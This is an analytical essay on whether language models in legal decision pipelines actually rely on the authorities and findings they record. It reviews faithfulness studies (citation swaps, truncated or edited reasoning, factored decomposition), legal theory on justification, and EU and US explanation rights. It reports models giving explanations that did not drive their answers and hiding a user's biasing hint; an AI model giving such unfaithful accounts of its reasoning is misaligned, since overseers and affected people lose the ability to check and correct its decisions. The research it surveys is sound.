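In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked whether a model's legal verdict depends on the authority it cites for that verdict. They tested seven open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets, mostly with 30 cases per model in each comparison. The prompt told the model to reason step by step, name the statute, precedent, test or clause it relied on, and finish with a verdict. The model produced all of this in a single run.

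In three datasets, the researchers kept the facts fixed and changed which legal authority the model was asked about. In their example, prison staff read a detained man's private medical correspondence without his consent. The model has to decide whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and, in a separate run, whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A typical model finds a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

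In the Supreme Court dataset (SCOTUS), the model decides whether an opinion belongs to a given area of law, and in ContractNLI, whether a non-disclosure agreement contains a given obligation. Sadhu and colleagues use "authority" loosely enough to cover both. In the fourth dataset, CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a US decision with the holding, or legal conclusion, blanked out, and must choose the right holding from five options. For this dataset, the researchers changed only the name of the precedent in the excerpt, to "Doe v. Roe".

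The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. This rate partly measures instruction-following, because the prompt told the models to name the authority and the researchers counted any mention of it. The table shows how often the verdict changed for the first pair of authorities in each dataset, as a range across models.

| Dataset | Change | Verdict changed, full sample | Verdict changed, where the correct answers differ |
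|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR (human rights) | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| SCOTUS (area of law) | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| ContractNLI (contracts) | Notice of compelled disclosure to non-solicitation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD (precedent) | Real case name to "Doe v. Roe" | 0–21.7% | Does not apply |

The third column is not directly comparable with the naming rate, because the right answer is sometimes the same for both questions. If a state violated neither article, a model that considered each one carefully would answer "no violation" both times. In ContractNLI, the correct answers differ for only 12 of the 30 contracts, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict in 40% of cases. The tested models changed theirs slightly more often. Qwen3-8B, for example, changed 13 verdicts: eight of the 12 that should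 have changed and five of the 18 that should not have.

Sadhu and colleagues address this by separately examining cases in which the correct answers, or gold labels, differ, so that a model answering both questions correctly must change its verdict. In ContractNLI, the rate of changed verdicts rose for all six models tested, to between 50% and 66.7%. For the two court datasets, they drew new samples of 30 such cases for five models, and the rate rose for three of the five in each dataset. The verdict still failed to change in many cases where it should have.

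An unchanged verdict in this subset always contains a mistake, but the mistake need not come from ignoring the authority. Suppose a model considers both clauses and answers each question correctly 76.7% of the time, which was Qwen3-8B's accuracy on ContractNLI. If its errors are independent, its two verdicts will differ when both are right or both are wrong:

0.767² + 0.233² ≈ 0.64

The observed rate was 66.7%, or eight of 12 contracts, so ordinary mistakes could account for the whole shortfall. Mistakes are a weaker explanation for the court results. Qwen3-8B was right in 88.9% of the human rights cases, which by the same formula predicts a changed answer in about 80% of the subset, but its answer changed in only 48.1%. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 92.9% of the Supreme Court cases, which predicts 87%, but its answer changed in 51.7%. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures cover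 only the first authority and a different mix of cases, and the models may have been much worse at the second question. Still, the court results are better evidence than the contract results that models sometimes reach a verdict from the facts regardless of which authority they are asked about.

A changed verdict does not prove that the model relied on the legal rule, either. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the human rights question without altering its meaning, between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts changed. When they replaced Article 3 with a made-up authority, two of the five models changed their verdicts more often than they had with Article 3.

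CaseHOLD avoids one difficulty, because replacing the case name leaves the question and the five possible answers unchanged. But the right answer also stays the same, so a good lawyer would not change her choice. If a model keeps its answer too, the name may be redundant because the rest of the excerpt contains everything needed to pick the holding, or the model may have ignored a name that it should have considered. Sadhu and colleagues say this experiment cannot distinguish these two explanations, and they base their argument mainly on the other datasets.

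Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find out when the model decides, using its internal activity at the end of each sentence to estimate which verdict it leaned towards. In every case they observed, the model named the authority before its verdict settled. This order offers little reassurance, because the model usually named the authority in its opening sentence, before the first reading was possible. They suggest that models restate the authority as a formality and then decide largely from the facts, but acknowledge that their method alone could have produced this pattern.

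The largest model changed 40% of its verdicts on the human rights cases, in the middle of the range, and 76.7% on the Supreme Court cases, the highest rate in the study. With 30 cases, most differences between models could be due to chance.

The right citation in a model's reasoning gives an auditor almost no evidence that the verdict depends on it, because the citation appears whether or not the verdict responds to a change of authority. The study does not measure how often models ignore the law they cite. It also does not test the effect of editing a step the model had written, because the researchers changed the question instead. Other experiments do change the written steps. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), for example, cuts the text short to see whether the answer stays the same.

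### Which pipelines the evidence reaches

A developer who uses a solver can reply that all these experiments tested free-form reasoning, where the model writes the steps and the answer in one text. A solver does not take the model's prose as input. If the question changes from Article 8 to Article 3, the solver loads a different rule and cannot simply carry over the old verdict.

The evidence applies directly to single-call designs such as *Chain of Logic*, so the reply does not help them. More structure within one call may even make matters worse, according to an experiment on a different task. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models judge which of two summaries of a document was better, then padded one summary with redundant text. When the models gave a verdict straight away, padding raised that summary's share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage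 points. When the prompt told them to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first, the increase was 9 to 14 points.

Tapwal and colleagues also tried a procedure that resembles a model-concluded pipeline. The model first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes alone and could not change them. Under this procedure, padding changed at most 2% of the verdicts. In another test, the researchers gave the models false labels showing which summary a language model had written, then corrected the labels after the verdict. The models changed their verdict in 5% to 22% of cases with locked notes, compared with 76% to 85% under either of the other procedures.

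Separate, fixed steps therefore seem to reduce the influence of irrelevant cues without removing it. The evidence is limited, because Tapwal and colleagues studied summaries, not legal rules, and reported no confidence intervals. The scoring prompt in their paper also includes the document and both labelled summaries, so only an instruction restricted the model to its notes. A pipeline in which the model reaches the conclusion without seeing the facts in its last call would enforce that restriction more strongly, but none of these studies tested one.

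When a solver applies the rule, the objection shifts to the extraction step, where a clerk's note or a tendency to answer "yes" can still influence a finding. The experiments on hints and reversed questions give a reason to expect this, but they did not involve legal predicates, so they don't show how often it happens in a hearsay or sentencing pipeline.

This objection only partly undermines Sadowski and Chudziak's use of explanations. They treat an explanation that fails to justify its finding as a warning sign, which fits Arcuschin and colleagues' view that written reasoning is useful for discounting answers. For example, a lawyer would have good grounds to distrust a finding that Martin's smile was a statement if the model's explanation was that he was standing near an officer. If the explanation was that he was responding to a direct question, she could test that argument against the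 facts, but she could not be sure that it had led the model to its finding.

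## The case that law needs reasons open to challenge, not a report of the computation

On a third view of transparency, a lawyer who can test the model's argument about Martin's nod does not need to know whether that argument produced the finding. Judges publish justifications for their decisions, and few people expect those justifications to describe how the judge reached the decision. A pipeline's record would then be transparent enough if it were contestable, meaning that the people affected could check each finding against the facts and the law and have a wrong one corrected. The theorists who made this argument wrote about judges, so it applies to pipelines only where a pipeline resembles a judge in the relevant ways.

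### Discovery and justification

In the early twentieth century, the American legal realists attacked the idea that a judge starts from a rule, adds the facts and deduces the result. Anderson (1992), in *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making*, quotes Judge Hutcheson, who said he brooded over a case until he had a hunch about the just outcome, then searched the rules and precedents for those that would justify it. The realist Jerome Frank thought most judges work backwards like this.

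Richard Wasserstrom replied in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that the realists and their opponents were describing different things. Discovery is how a judge reaches a conclusion, whether by a hunch, an emotion or a habit of mind. Justification is how the judge tests that conclusion and shows that legal rules and good reasons support it. Anderson recounts Wasserstrom's example of a scientist who writes 1,000 chemical combinations on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces a vaccine against cancer. Only tests can establish whether the vaccine works, however the scientist chose it. Wasserstrom regarded a judge's written opinion as a report of the justification, and he did not count a hunch as a justification for a binding decision.

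A lawyer using the hearsay pipeline wants to know whether Martin asserted anything when he smiled and nodded at an officer's question. That depends on Martin and on the law of evidence. An account of the computation that led the model to treat his smile as an answer would not help her decide it.

In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer (2009) says the conventional wisdom is almost certainly that judicial opinions present discretionary choices as if earlier cases had compelled them. He concludes that people exaggerate the importance of judicial candour, at least while accurate reporting remains more an aspiration than a reality. He also points out that courts often give no reasons. Juries are normally not allowed to explain their verdicts, and trial judges rule on most objections with a single word. In the term that began in October 2006, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided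 73 cases with full opinions. Someone who accepts a jury's verdict without reasons needs to explain why a pipeline, unlike a jury, should have to disclose its computation.

Frank wanted judges to disclose what had moved them. He believed that a judge's prejudices have more influence when they stay hidden, and that if judges disclosed the actual grounds for every opinion, the bigoted and dishonest ones "would lose their disguises". Wasserstrom instead set the hunch aside and examined the justification. The realists' description of judging is therefore compatible with two opposite recommendations.

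*Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (Silveira 2014) distinguishes several standards that lawyers tend to conflate when they call a decision justified. The philosopher Joseph Raz requires only that a decision conform to the reasons that apply, even if the person reached it by chance. A procedural standard requires that someone took certain steps, which Silveira compares to ticking boxes. A stricter standard requires that particular reasons actually influenced the decision. A pipeline's log satisfies the procedural standard because it shows that a model call ran for each predicate. A lawyer who checks a finding against the facts is testing whether it conforms to good reasons. Only the strict standard requires a faithful explanation of how the decision was reached, and defenders of contestability don't need that standard.

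### Whether a finding can be tested independently

The vaccine example works because scientists can test the vaccine without consulting the person who drew the slip. Some predicates can also be checked independently, such as the number of deaths in Shen and colleagues' sentencing system. No comparable test exists for the purpose of a piece of evidence. A lawyer can only weigh arguments about that purpose, starting with the one the model wrote.

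The realists worried about this in human courts. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "You can give any conclusion a logical form." Even so, the duty to justify a decision constrains a judge somewhat. Frank thought that a reasonable judge who could not find acceptable premises for a conclusion would abandon it and look for another, and Schauer notes that judges talk of judgments that "will not write". A language model may be able to write a justification for almost any conclusion, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when Arcuschin and colleagues reversed their question about the river. If a model can argue for either finding, the existence of an argument for one is weak evidence for it, and the reader has to do all the testing. How well readers do this is an empirical question.

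A party may also want to contest the choice of one reading of a rule over another, which the record does not justify. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, whose work Anderson discusses at length, divided legal justification into two levels. At the first, the judge shows that the conclusion follows from a valid rule and the proven facts, which is what a solver does when it applies the hearsay formula. But rival readings of a rule can each support a valid deduction, so at the second level the judge has to give reasons for choosing one, based on its consequences and how well it fits the rest of the law.

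Suppose Martin's lawyer accepts that he smiled in reply to the officer, but argues that a smile should never count as an assertion. She is disputing the predicate's meaning, but the record may contain only the developer's definition and a label of "true". Her challenge can have an effect only if someone with authority over the definition answers it.

Zenon Bankowski, another theorist in Anderson's survey, denied that discovery and justification can be separated. He argued that how people search for the truth partly determines what they find. His point applies to term identification. If a witness repeats two out-of-court remarks and the model marks only one as a statement, the pipeline makes no findings about the other, so the record contains nothing about it to contest. The party who knows the testimony may notice the gap, but an auditor who reads only the record will not, however well the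 model has justified its findings.

### Reasons that bind the next decision

Frederick Schauer argues, in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. When the California Supreme Court held that a sand pile in which a boy had died was not an "attractive nuisance", it gave reasons that covered sand piles in general. Schauer's account of why stated reasons matter does not depend on their being the judge's real motives.

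Giving a reason therefore commits the giver to following it in later cases, at least presumptively. Someone who supports Oxfam because it feeds starving children can still refuse to support a friend's similar charity, but the friend may fairly ask what the difference is. In court, a lawyer can quote the words of an earlier opinion, and an opposing lawyer who wants to avoid following them has to persuade the judge that they do not apply.

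This commitment makes a judge's hidden motive less important, because her stated reason has practical force after the decision. Suppose the judge in the tenant's case dislikes landlords. She rules that the caretaker's message is not hearsay, and her written reason is that the tenant offers it to show a warning. That reason may have played no part in her decision. But if a landlord later offers a tenant's message for the same purpose, he can quote her ruling, and she must follow it or explain why his case is different. A higher court can also reject the reason if it is bad law.

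A model's explanation does not gain force this way. Suppose the model marked the purpose predicate false because the word "warned" appeared in the facts, but explained the finding by the tenant's purpose. In the next file, another tenant offers a similar message for the same purpose, but the facts say that the caretaker "told" the landlord about the alarm. The first explanation also covers this case, yet the model may mark the predicate true. The model has no memory of the first case unless someone supplies that case, and its earlier explanation never determined how it sorted messages.

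A stated reason that did not produce the decision cannot by itself ensure that like cases are treated alike. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer adds that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is almost empty until someone specifies what makes cases alike. If cases are alike when their facts contain the word "warned", the imagined model does treat like cases alike. But its explanation states a different test, which a lawyer would accept and the parties will rely on to predict what the system will do next.

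An agency, unlike the model, could commit to standing by the reasons in its records. It could announce that it will search earlier records for similar facts and correct any finding that departs from a reason it has already given. The searchable entries in Sadowski and Chudziak's 2026 system would make this search easier. Officials would then secure equal treatment by enforcing the stated reasons, and would need to do so only for predicates that require interpretation, since a solver already applies the encoded rule uniformly.

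Human courts do not always keep their commitments either. In *Shelley v. Kraemer*, the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever the state enforces it. Schauer observes that the Court was unwilling to follow that reason in every later case about wills, contracts or trespass. Lawyers call such decisions unprincipled, and they can do so because the Court published its reason. Similarly, even an unfaithful explanation would give the second tenant grounds for complaint, but she would first have to learn of the earlier case. Parties to a court dispute can usually find earlier cases in published opinions, but she may not be able to find them in a private company's records.

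### When correcting a finding changes nothing

A party may prove that a finding is wrong and still get the same outcome. Sometimes this is proper, as when the record contains two sufficient grounds for "not hearsay" and she disproves only one. She can see which finding to attack next, as a losing party can when a judge rests a decision on two independent grounds.

If the conclusion never depended on the findings, a party could win every argument about the record and still lose, without learning what else to challenge. The right to contest would let her correct the document but not obtain a new decision. Contestability therefore requires the conclusion to depend causally on the findings, which the distinction between discovery and justification does not ensure. The explanation for each finding need not be the model's actual reason, but whoever decides the challenge must work out the conclusion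 again from the corrected findings.

A solver can work out a new conclusion from a corrected finding, and so can an official who takes over the case. If the official decides the case afresh, the pipeline's record has much the same role as a barrister's written argument. The judge decides whether the barrister's submissions are right, so it doesn't matter whether she believes them or how she thought of them. The argument for contestability is strongest here. It is weaker where a model draws the conclusion and the agency answers a challenge by running the model again, because the argument then depends on whether the model's conclusion responds to the corrected finding, which edit tests can measure.

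### EU data protection law: the procedure "actually applied"

EU law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, and the EU's highest court has ruled on what kind of explanation that right requires. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

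The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the meaning of that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. This information indicated that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear indications that the information was "contrary to the facts", because the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month.

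CK could read the explanation she was given, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that had led to her rejection. She had no reason to contest it, because it showed a good score. The Vienna court worried that if people could not verify such information, companies could supply false explanations and the right of access would become useless.

Like the defenders of contestability, the Court of Justice held that the main purpose of giving people this information is to let them express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. It therefore recognised a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result, so a merely plausible record is not enough. If the real profiling differed from what Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company had to explain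 how it had reached the real result.

Under the judgment, the explanation has to let the person understand which of her personal data the system used and how. It does not have to be a complete account of the computation. The judges ruled out both a bare mathematical formula and "the detailed description of all the steps", because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company that handed over a pipeline's entire record might therefore fail to comply even if every entry were accurate.

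The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, an applicant might learn that she would have passed with a longer history at her current address. This resembles an edit test, but it changes the person's data instead of a recorded step. The statement must also be true of the system that made the decision, so a model cannot reliably produce it by writing what sounds likely. The company would have to change the data and run the system again, or calculate the effect from a known formula.

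The case concerned a credit score, and the judges did not consider explanations that a language model writes about its own findings. But their standard clearly covers some of the ways a pipeline's record can mislead. Suppose a landlord uses an automated system to reject prospective tenants, and a clerk's note about one applicant leads the model to mark her as unreliable. If the record attributes the finding to her income and omits the note, it conceals personal data that the system used and would probably breach the GDPR. It is less clear whether the landlord must also disclose that the model reacted to a single word in the note. A court could regard that reaction as a principle actually applied, or as a detail of the computation that an intelligible explanation may leave out.

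CK's right to check the explanation herself has limits. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the result. The Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrets, or protecting other people's data, must submit the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. For pipelines, an authority could therefore examine the prompts and the model's behaviour while the person affected receives only a summary.

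These duties apply mainly to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If an official approves each finding before a solver runs, as the prosecutor does in Lee's design, the decision is probably not based "solely" on automated processing, as long as the official does more than click through the findings.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers some decisions in which a person has the final say. Article 86 applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except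 those in point 2, on critical infrastructure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Annex III includes employment, education, law enforcement, access to essential services and the administration of justice, so a court's hearsay pipeline could well be covered.

The two parts of this duty require different kinds of accuracy. The system's role is a matter of fact. If an agency tells a claimant that the model only summarised her file, when it also decided which conditions she met, the explanation is false however sensible the agency's reasons are. The "main elements of the decision" could be the grounds on which the official justifies it, as in a judge's opinion. Article 86 does not contain the words "actually applied", so an agency could argue that a sound justification is enough for those elements. A court might still interpret the article in line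 with the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which also derived the duty to explain from a general requirement of meaningful information.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments published in July 2026, postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the main duties of those who make and use them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Those rules are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date appears to govern Article 86. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules do not yet apply to Annex III systems. A claimant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 can expect the agency to raise that objection.

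### Due process in the United States

American constitutional law approaches the problem through fair procedure. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a school district had used scores from a private company's software in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The software estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and the company kept its methods secret. A federal trial court allowed the teachers' due-process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct.

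A well-written explanation of each score would not have answered that objection, because the teachers needed to find errors in the calculation that had produced their scores, and a plausible account of some other calculation would not reveal them. If a solver draws the pipeline's conclusion, an employee could repeat that last step from the recorded findings and confirm that the conclusion followed. To check the findings, she would need to compare them with the evidence in her file. Rerunning the extraction calls would be a less reliable check, because the model might answer differently the second time or repeat the same mistake.

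## Does the answer change when a recorded step is changed?

If a lawyer corrects a finding in a pipeline's record, the conclusion should change whenever the rule requires it. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether editing a recorded step changes the answer, mostly on science questions, arithmetic, fact-checking and computer code. No published study appears to have tested this on a decomposed legal pipeline, so the evidence about such pipelines comes from other tasks and from how each design passes information from one step to the next.

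### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues had a 175-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions from eight collections. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer again. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably did not need the rest of its reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three collections of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a collection of algebra word problems.

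The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's working. In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. They replaced a sentence in the working with one that used 20% instead of 24%. The model continued from the false figure and got 6%, which was not one of the options, and it chose 4.67%. It had clearly used the altered sentence, but nothing in the altered working implied 4.67%, and the test recorded only that the answer had changed.

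On seven of the eight collections, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after writing its reasoning than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often answer confidently without the reasoning and so relies on it less. Both models are now very old, but later experiments found the same pattern in some tasks.

### Answering sub-questions in isolation

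In a companion study, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked whether splitting a question into parts makes a model rely more on what it writes. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In the first, the model wrote sub-questions, their answers and the final answer in a single context. In the second, called factored decomposition, a separate call answered each sub-question without seeing the original question, and a final call received the original question and the collected answers.

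One of their questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The sub-questions are when each band formed, the answers are 1996 and 2004, and the final answer is yes. The researchers used 300 questions from each of four collections and tested a single model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
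|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The sensitivity score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. Factored decomposition was the most faithful of the three methods on all three measures, but the least accurate.

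The figures for biased prompts average two experiments. Nearly all of the effect came from the one in which the user suggested a wrong answer, where accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with decomposition in one context and 9.2 with factored decomposition. The model never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning the researchers checked.

Isolation helps because it removes one way the suggestion can influence the findings. Suppose the user adds that the answer is probably no. A call that receives only the question "When was the band The Shins formed?" cannot change the date to fit this remark. When the model answers everything in one context, it has already read the remark before it writes the date. Labelling sub-questions within one context gave no protection, and did worse here than plain chain of thought. Even with isolation, the suggestion can still have an influence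 through the calls that write the sub-questions and give the final answer, because both work from the original question.

The hearsay pipeline makes separate calls, but its extraction calls read the whole case, so they lack this protection. A developer could add it for some predicates. For example, the call that decides whether Martin nodded outside court could receive only the passage about where he was, so a clerk's note elsewhere in the file could not affect it. The purpose of a piece of evidence is harder to isolate, because the model needs to know the issue and much of the surrounding story. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem when their model wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question.

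Their test with inserted mistakes also lacks a benchmark for success. If a mistake changes the year The Shins formed from 1996 to 1998, they still formed before Paramore, so the answer should stay the same. The model changed its answer in 33.6% of cases, but nobody worked out how often it should have.

### Edits with only one right answer

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided that problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed calculation turns the recorded steps into the answer, so they could compute the answer that any edited record required. They tested twelve open-weight models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, on four benchmarks, none of which involved law.

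The model wrote the steps and an answer. The researchers then edited the steps, put them back into the prompt as if the model had written them, and had it write only the answer. The prompt still contained the original question, so the model could still answer from the question.

Write m for the recorded steps, y for the model's answer and C(m) for the answer that the fixed calculation gives from those steps. After the edit, these become m′, y′ and C(m′). The paper defines two rates over N cases:

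F_ID = (number of cases in which C(m) = y) / N

F_Strong = (number of cases in which C(m) = y and C(m′) = y′) / N

F_ID measures how often the model's answer follows from its own steps before the edit (self-consistency). F_Strong measures strong faithfulness, which requires the answer to follow from the steps both before and after the edit. A model that doesn't use its steps can still be self-consistent if it reaches the same answer in another way.

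In one benchmark, the model grades students' chemistry answers with a checklist, and the grade is the number of items it marks true. One student explained why removing each further electron from a silicon atom takes more energy. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight items true and gave a grade of 7, so it was self-consistent. When the researchers changed one item to false, the model gave a 6, which makes this case strongly faithful.

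For another student, the model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. The researchers replaced its checklist with the correct one, which had two true items, and the model gave a 2. It followed the correction, but the case is not strongly faithful, because the original grade did not match the original checklist. (The paper describes that checklist as supporting a 6, although only four of its items are true.)

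The table averages the published scores of all twelve models.

| Benchmark | Recorded steps | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Consistent both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grading checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | Yes/no answers about a factual claim | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | Formal query about a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | Values of a program's variables, line by line | 46% | 30% | 23% |

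Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between F_ID and F_Strong, which they put at around 18 to 23 percentage points on every benchmark except TabFact. For AVeriTeC, they report a fall from about 0.72 to 0.49. Those figures match the averages for the eleven smaller models. With the largest model included, the averages are 0.70 and 0.46.

Some of this gap would appear even if the edits made no difference. Suppose a model's answer matches its steps 72% of the time, whether or not anyone has edited them. If the mismatches are independent, the answer will match both the original and the edited steps in 0.72² ≈ 0.52 of cases, not far above the reported 0.49. The same hard cases probably cause mismatches both times, which would make the expected gap smaller, but the size of the gap alone is not enough to determine how much the edits mattered.

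Comparing consistency before and after the edit is more informative. Consistency fell by about 15 points on AVeriTeC and 16 on CRUXEval, but only slightly on RiceChem. On TabFact it rose, because before the edit the models had often given answers that did not follow from the queries they had written.

The clearest failure comes from the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on CRUXEval, where the model traces a short program line by line and then gives its output. If y is 4 in the trace and the last line returns y × 2, the output is 8. If the researchers change y to 7, the output should be 14. Qwen3-235B was self-consistent in 74% of cases but strongly faithful in only 16%, far below the 55% expected if its errors were independent. It was also the most accurate of the twelve models on this task. Falcon-3 3B, a much smaller and less accurate model, was about as consistent after the edits as before them.

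### Corrections and introduced errors

The researchers replaced the model's recorded steps with correct ones if they were wrong, and introduced an error if they were correct. Most models' answers followed the introduced errors more often than the corrections. The difference was largest in grading and in checking tables, and smallest in fact-checking.

This result is discouraging because a reviewer in a legal case would mainly be making corrections. It is also surprising, because a correction brings the record into line with the facts, so even a model that ignored the record could reach the required answer by working from the facts. When the change introduces an error, the facts support a different answer from the required one.

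However, the cases with corrected records are likely to be harder than those with introduced errors, because the researchers could correct a record only where the model had already misread the input. A correction may also change several entries at once. Correcting the second student's checklist took two changes, while introducing an error into the first student's took one. The difference may therefore reflect harder cases as much as any resistance to correction.

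### Why models fail to follow an edited record

Somov and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may be unable to work out what the steps imply, for example when it writes a complicated table query but cannot execute it. Or it may bypass the steps and answer from the original question.

The main reason models fail to follow an edited step seems to differ between benchmarks. In chemistry grading, average accuracy was under 30% with or without a checklist, so the models had no easy way to reach the right grade directly. Larger models generally followed edited checklists better, as one would expect if the difficulty was adding up the items. On CRUXEval, a strong model can work out the program's output from the source code alone. The larger Qwen models became less consistent with the edited trace, which fits the explanation that they bypassed it.

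The AVeriTeC results are harder to interpret. Without any checklist, the models judged 82% of the claims correctly on average, so they could often reach the verdict without it. The printed instructions also require the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't state the rule for combining the yes/no answers, although the solved examples in the prompt may convey it. Some models may have failed because the rule was unclear. In a legal pipeline, the prompt would normally state it.

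To remove the difficulty of the final calculation, the researchers had eight models pass the steps to an ordinary program that did the calculation, and they treated its result as the answer. The gap between F_ID and F_Strong then fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and benchmark. Two small models still had large gaps in chemistry grading (0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B), apparently because they had trouble copying the checklist into their request to the program.

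The paper concludes that the failures are largely computational. But with the tool, the model no longer writes the answer, which also prevents bypassing, so the tool's success is consistent with either explanation. Somov and colleagues themselves interpret the recovery on CRUXEval as evidence of bypassing.

A small gap does not guarantee a useful system, either. Llama-3.2 3B had no gap on TabFact even without the tool, because its answers never matched its queries. With the tool, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, probably because a model can sometimes reach the right answer after recording wrong steps, whereas a tool always returns the answer that the recorded steps imply. A legal pipeline that forces its conclusion to follow from its findings faces the same trade-off.

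Stronger instructions had mixed effects. The standard prompt included no warning that the steps might have been edited, so a model could reasonably treat a step that contradicted the question as a mistake. The strongest version instructed the model to treat the steps as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense. F_Strong for Qwen-3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.63 in chemistry grading but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact-checking, while for Llama-3.1 8B it fell in chemistry grading and rose in fact-checking.

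The researchers conclude that prompting gives only limited improvements, which is fair on average but not for every model. In fact-checking, Qwen-3 32B rose from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. Qwen3-235B fell to 0.01, and its accuracy fell to zero. Qwen3-235B had probably stopped answering in the required format, because a model that only judged badly would still get some questions with two possible answers right.

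They also trained two models on pairs of answers, rewarding the answer that followed the edited steps over the one that kept the original conclusion. F_Strong for Qwen-3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.73 in chemistry grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 on program traces. In fact-checking, the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its self-consistency from 0.72 to 0.93, but F_Strong fell from 0.31 to 0.29. A developer who checked only whether the answers were right and matched their recorded steps would have seen a large improvement, although the model followed edits no better than before.

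A failed edit test is only indirect evidence about how the model reached its original answer, because an edited record is an artificial input. When an edited finding contradicts the facts in the prompt, a model may rely on the facts, even if it normally works from its own findings. This limitation matters less to a lawyer who has proved that a finding is wrong. She needs the conclusion to respond to her correction, and the test measures whether it does.

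The results also come from models of moderate ability by current standards, and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' longer reasoning mode. The percentages do not carry over to the commercial models that a court or agency might use today.

### The same edit in three designs

If a reviewer accepts that Martin smiled out of nerves and changes "is a statement" to false, the pipeline's design determines whether the conclusion changes to "not hearsay".

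In a single-call design, the reviewer has to put the edited steps back into the prompt and let the model finish, as Somov and colleagues did. The prompt still contains the officer's question and the nod, so the model may write "hearsay" again. The same can happen in a model-concluded pipeline whose last call receives the facts. Somov and colleagues' experiments are most relevant to these two designs.

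If the last call receives only the predicates, the main remaining risk is that the model combines them wrongly. That risk should be small for five conditions joined by "and", and larger for a statute with nested exceptions. All the experiments kept the original question in the prompt, so they do not show how much removing it would help.
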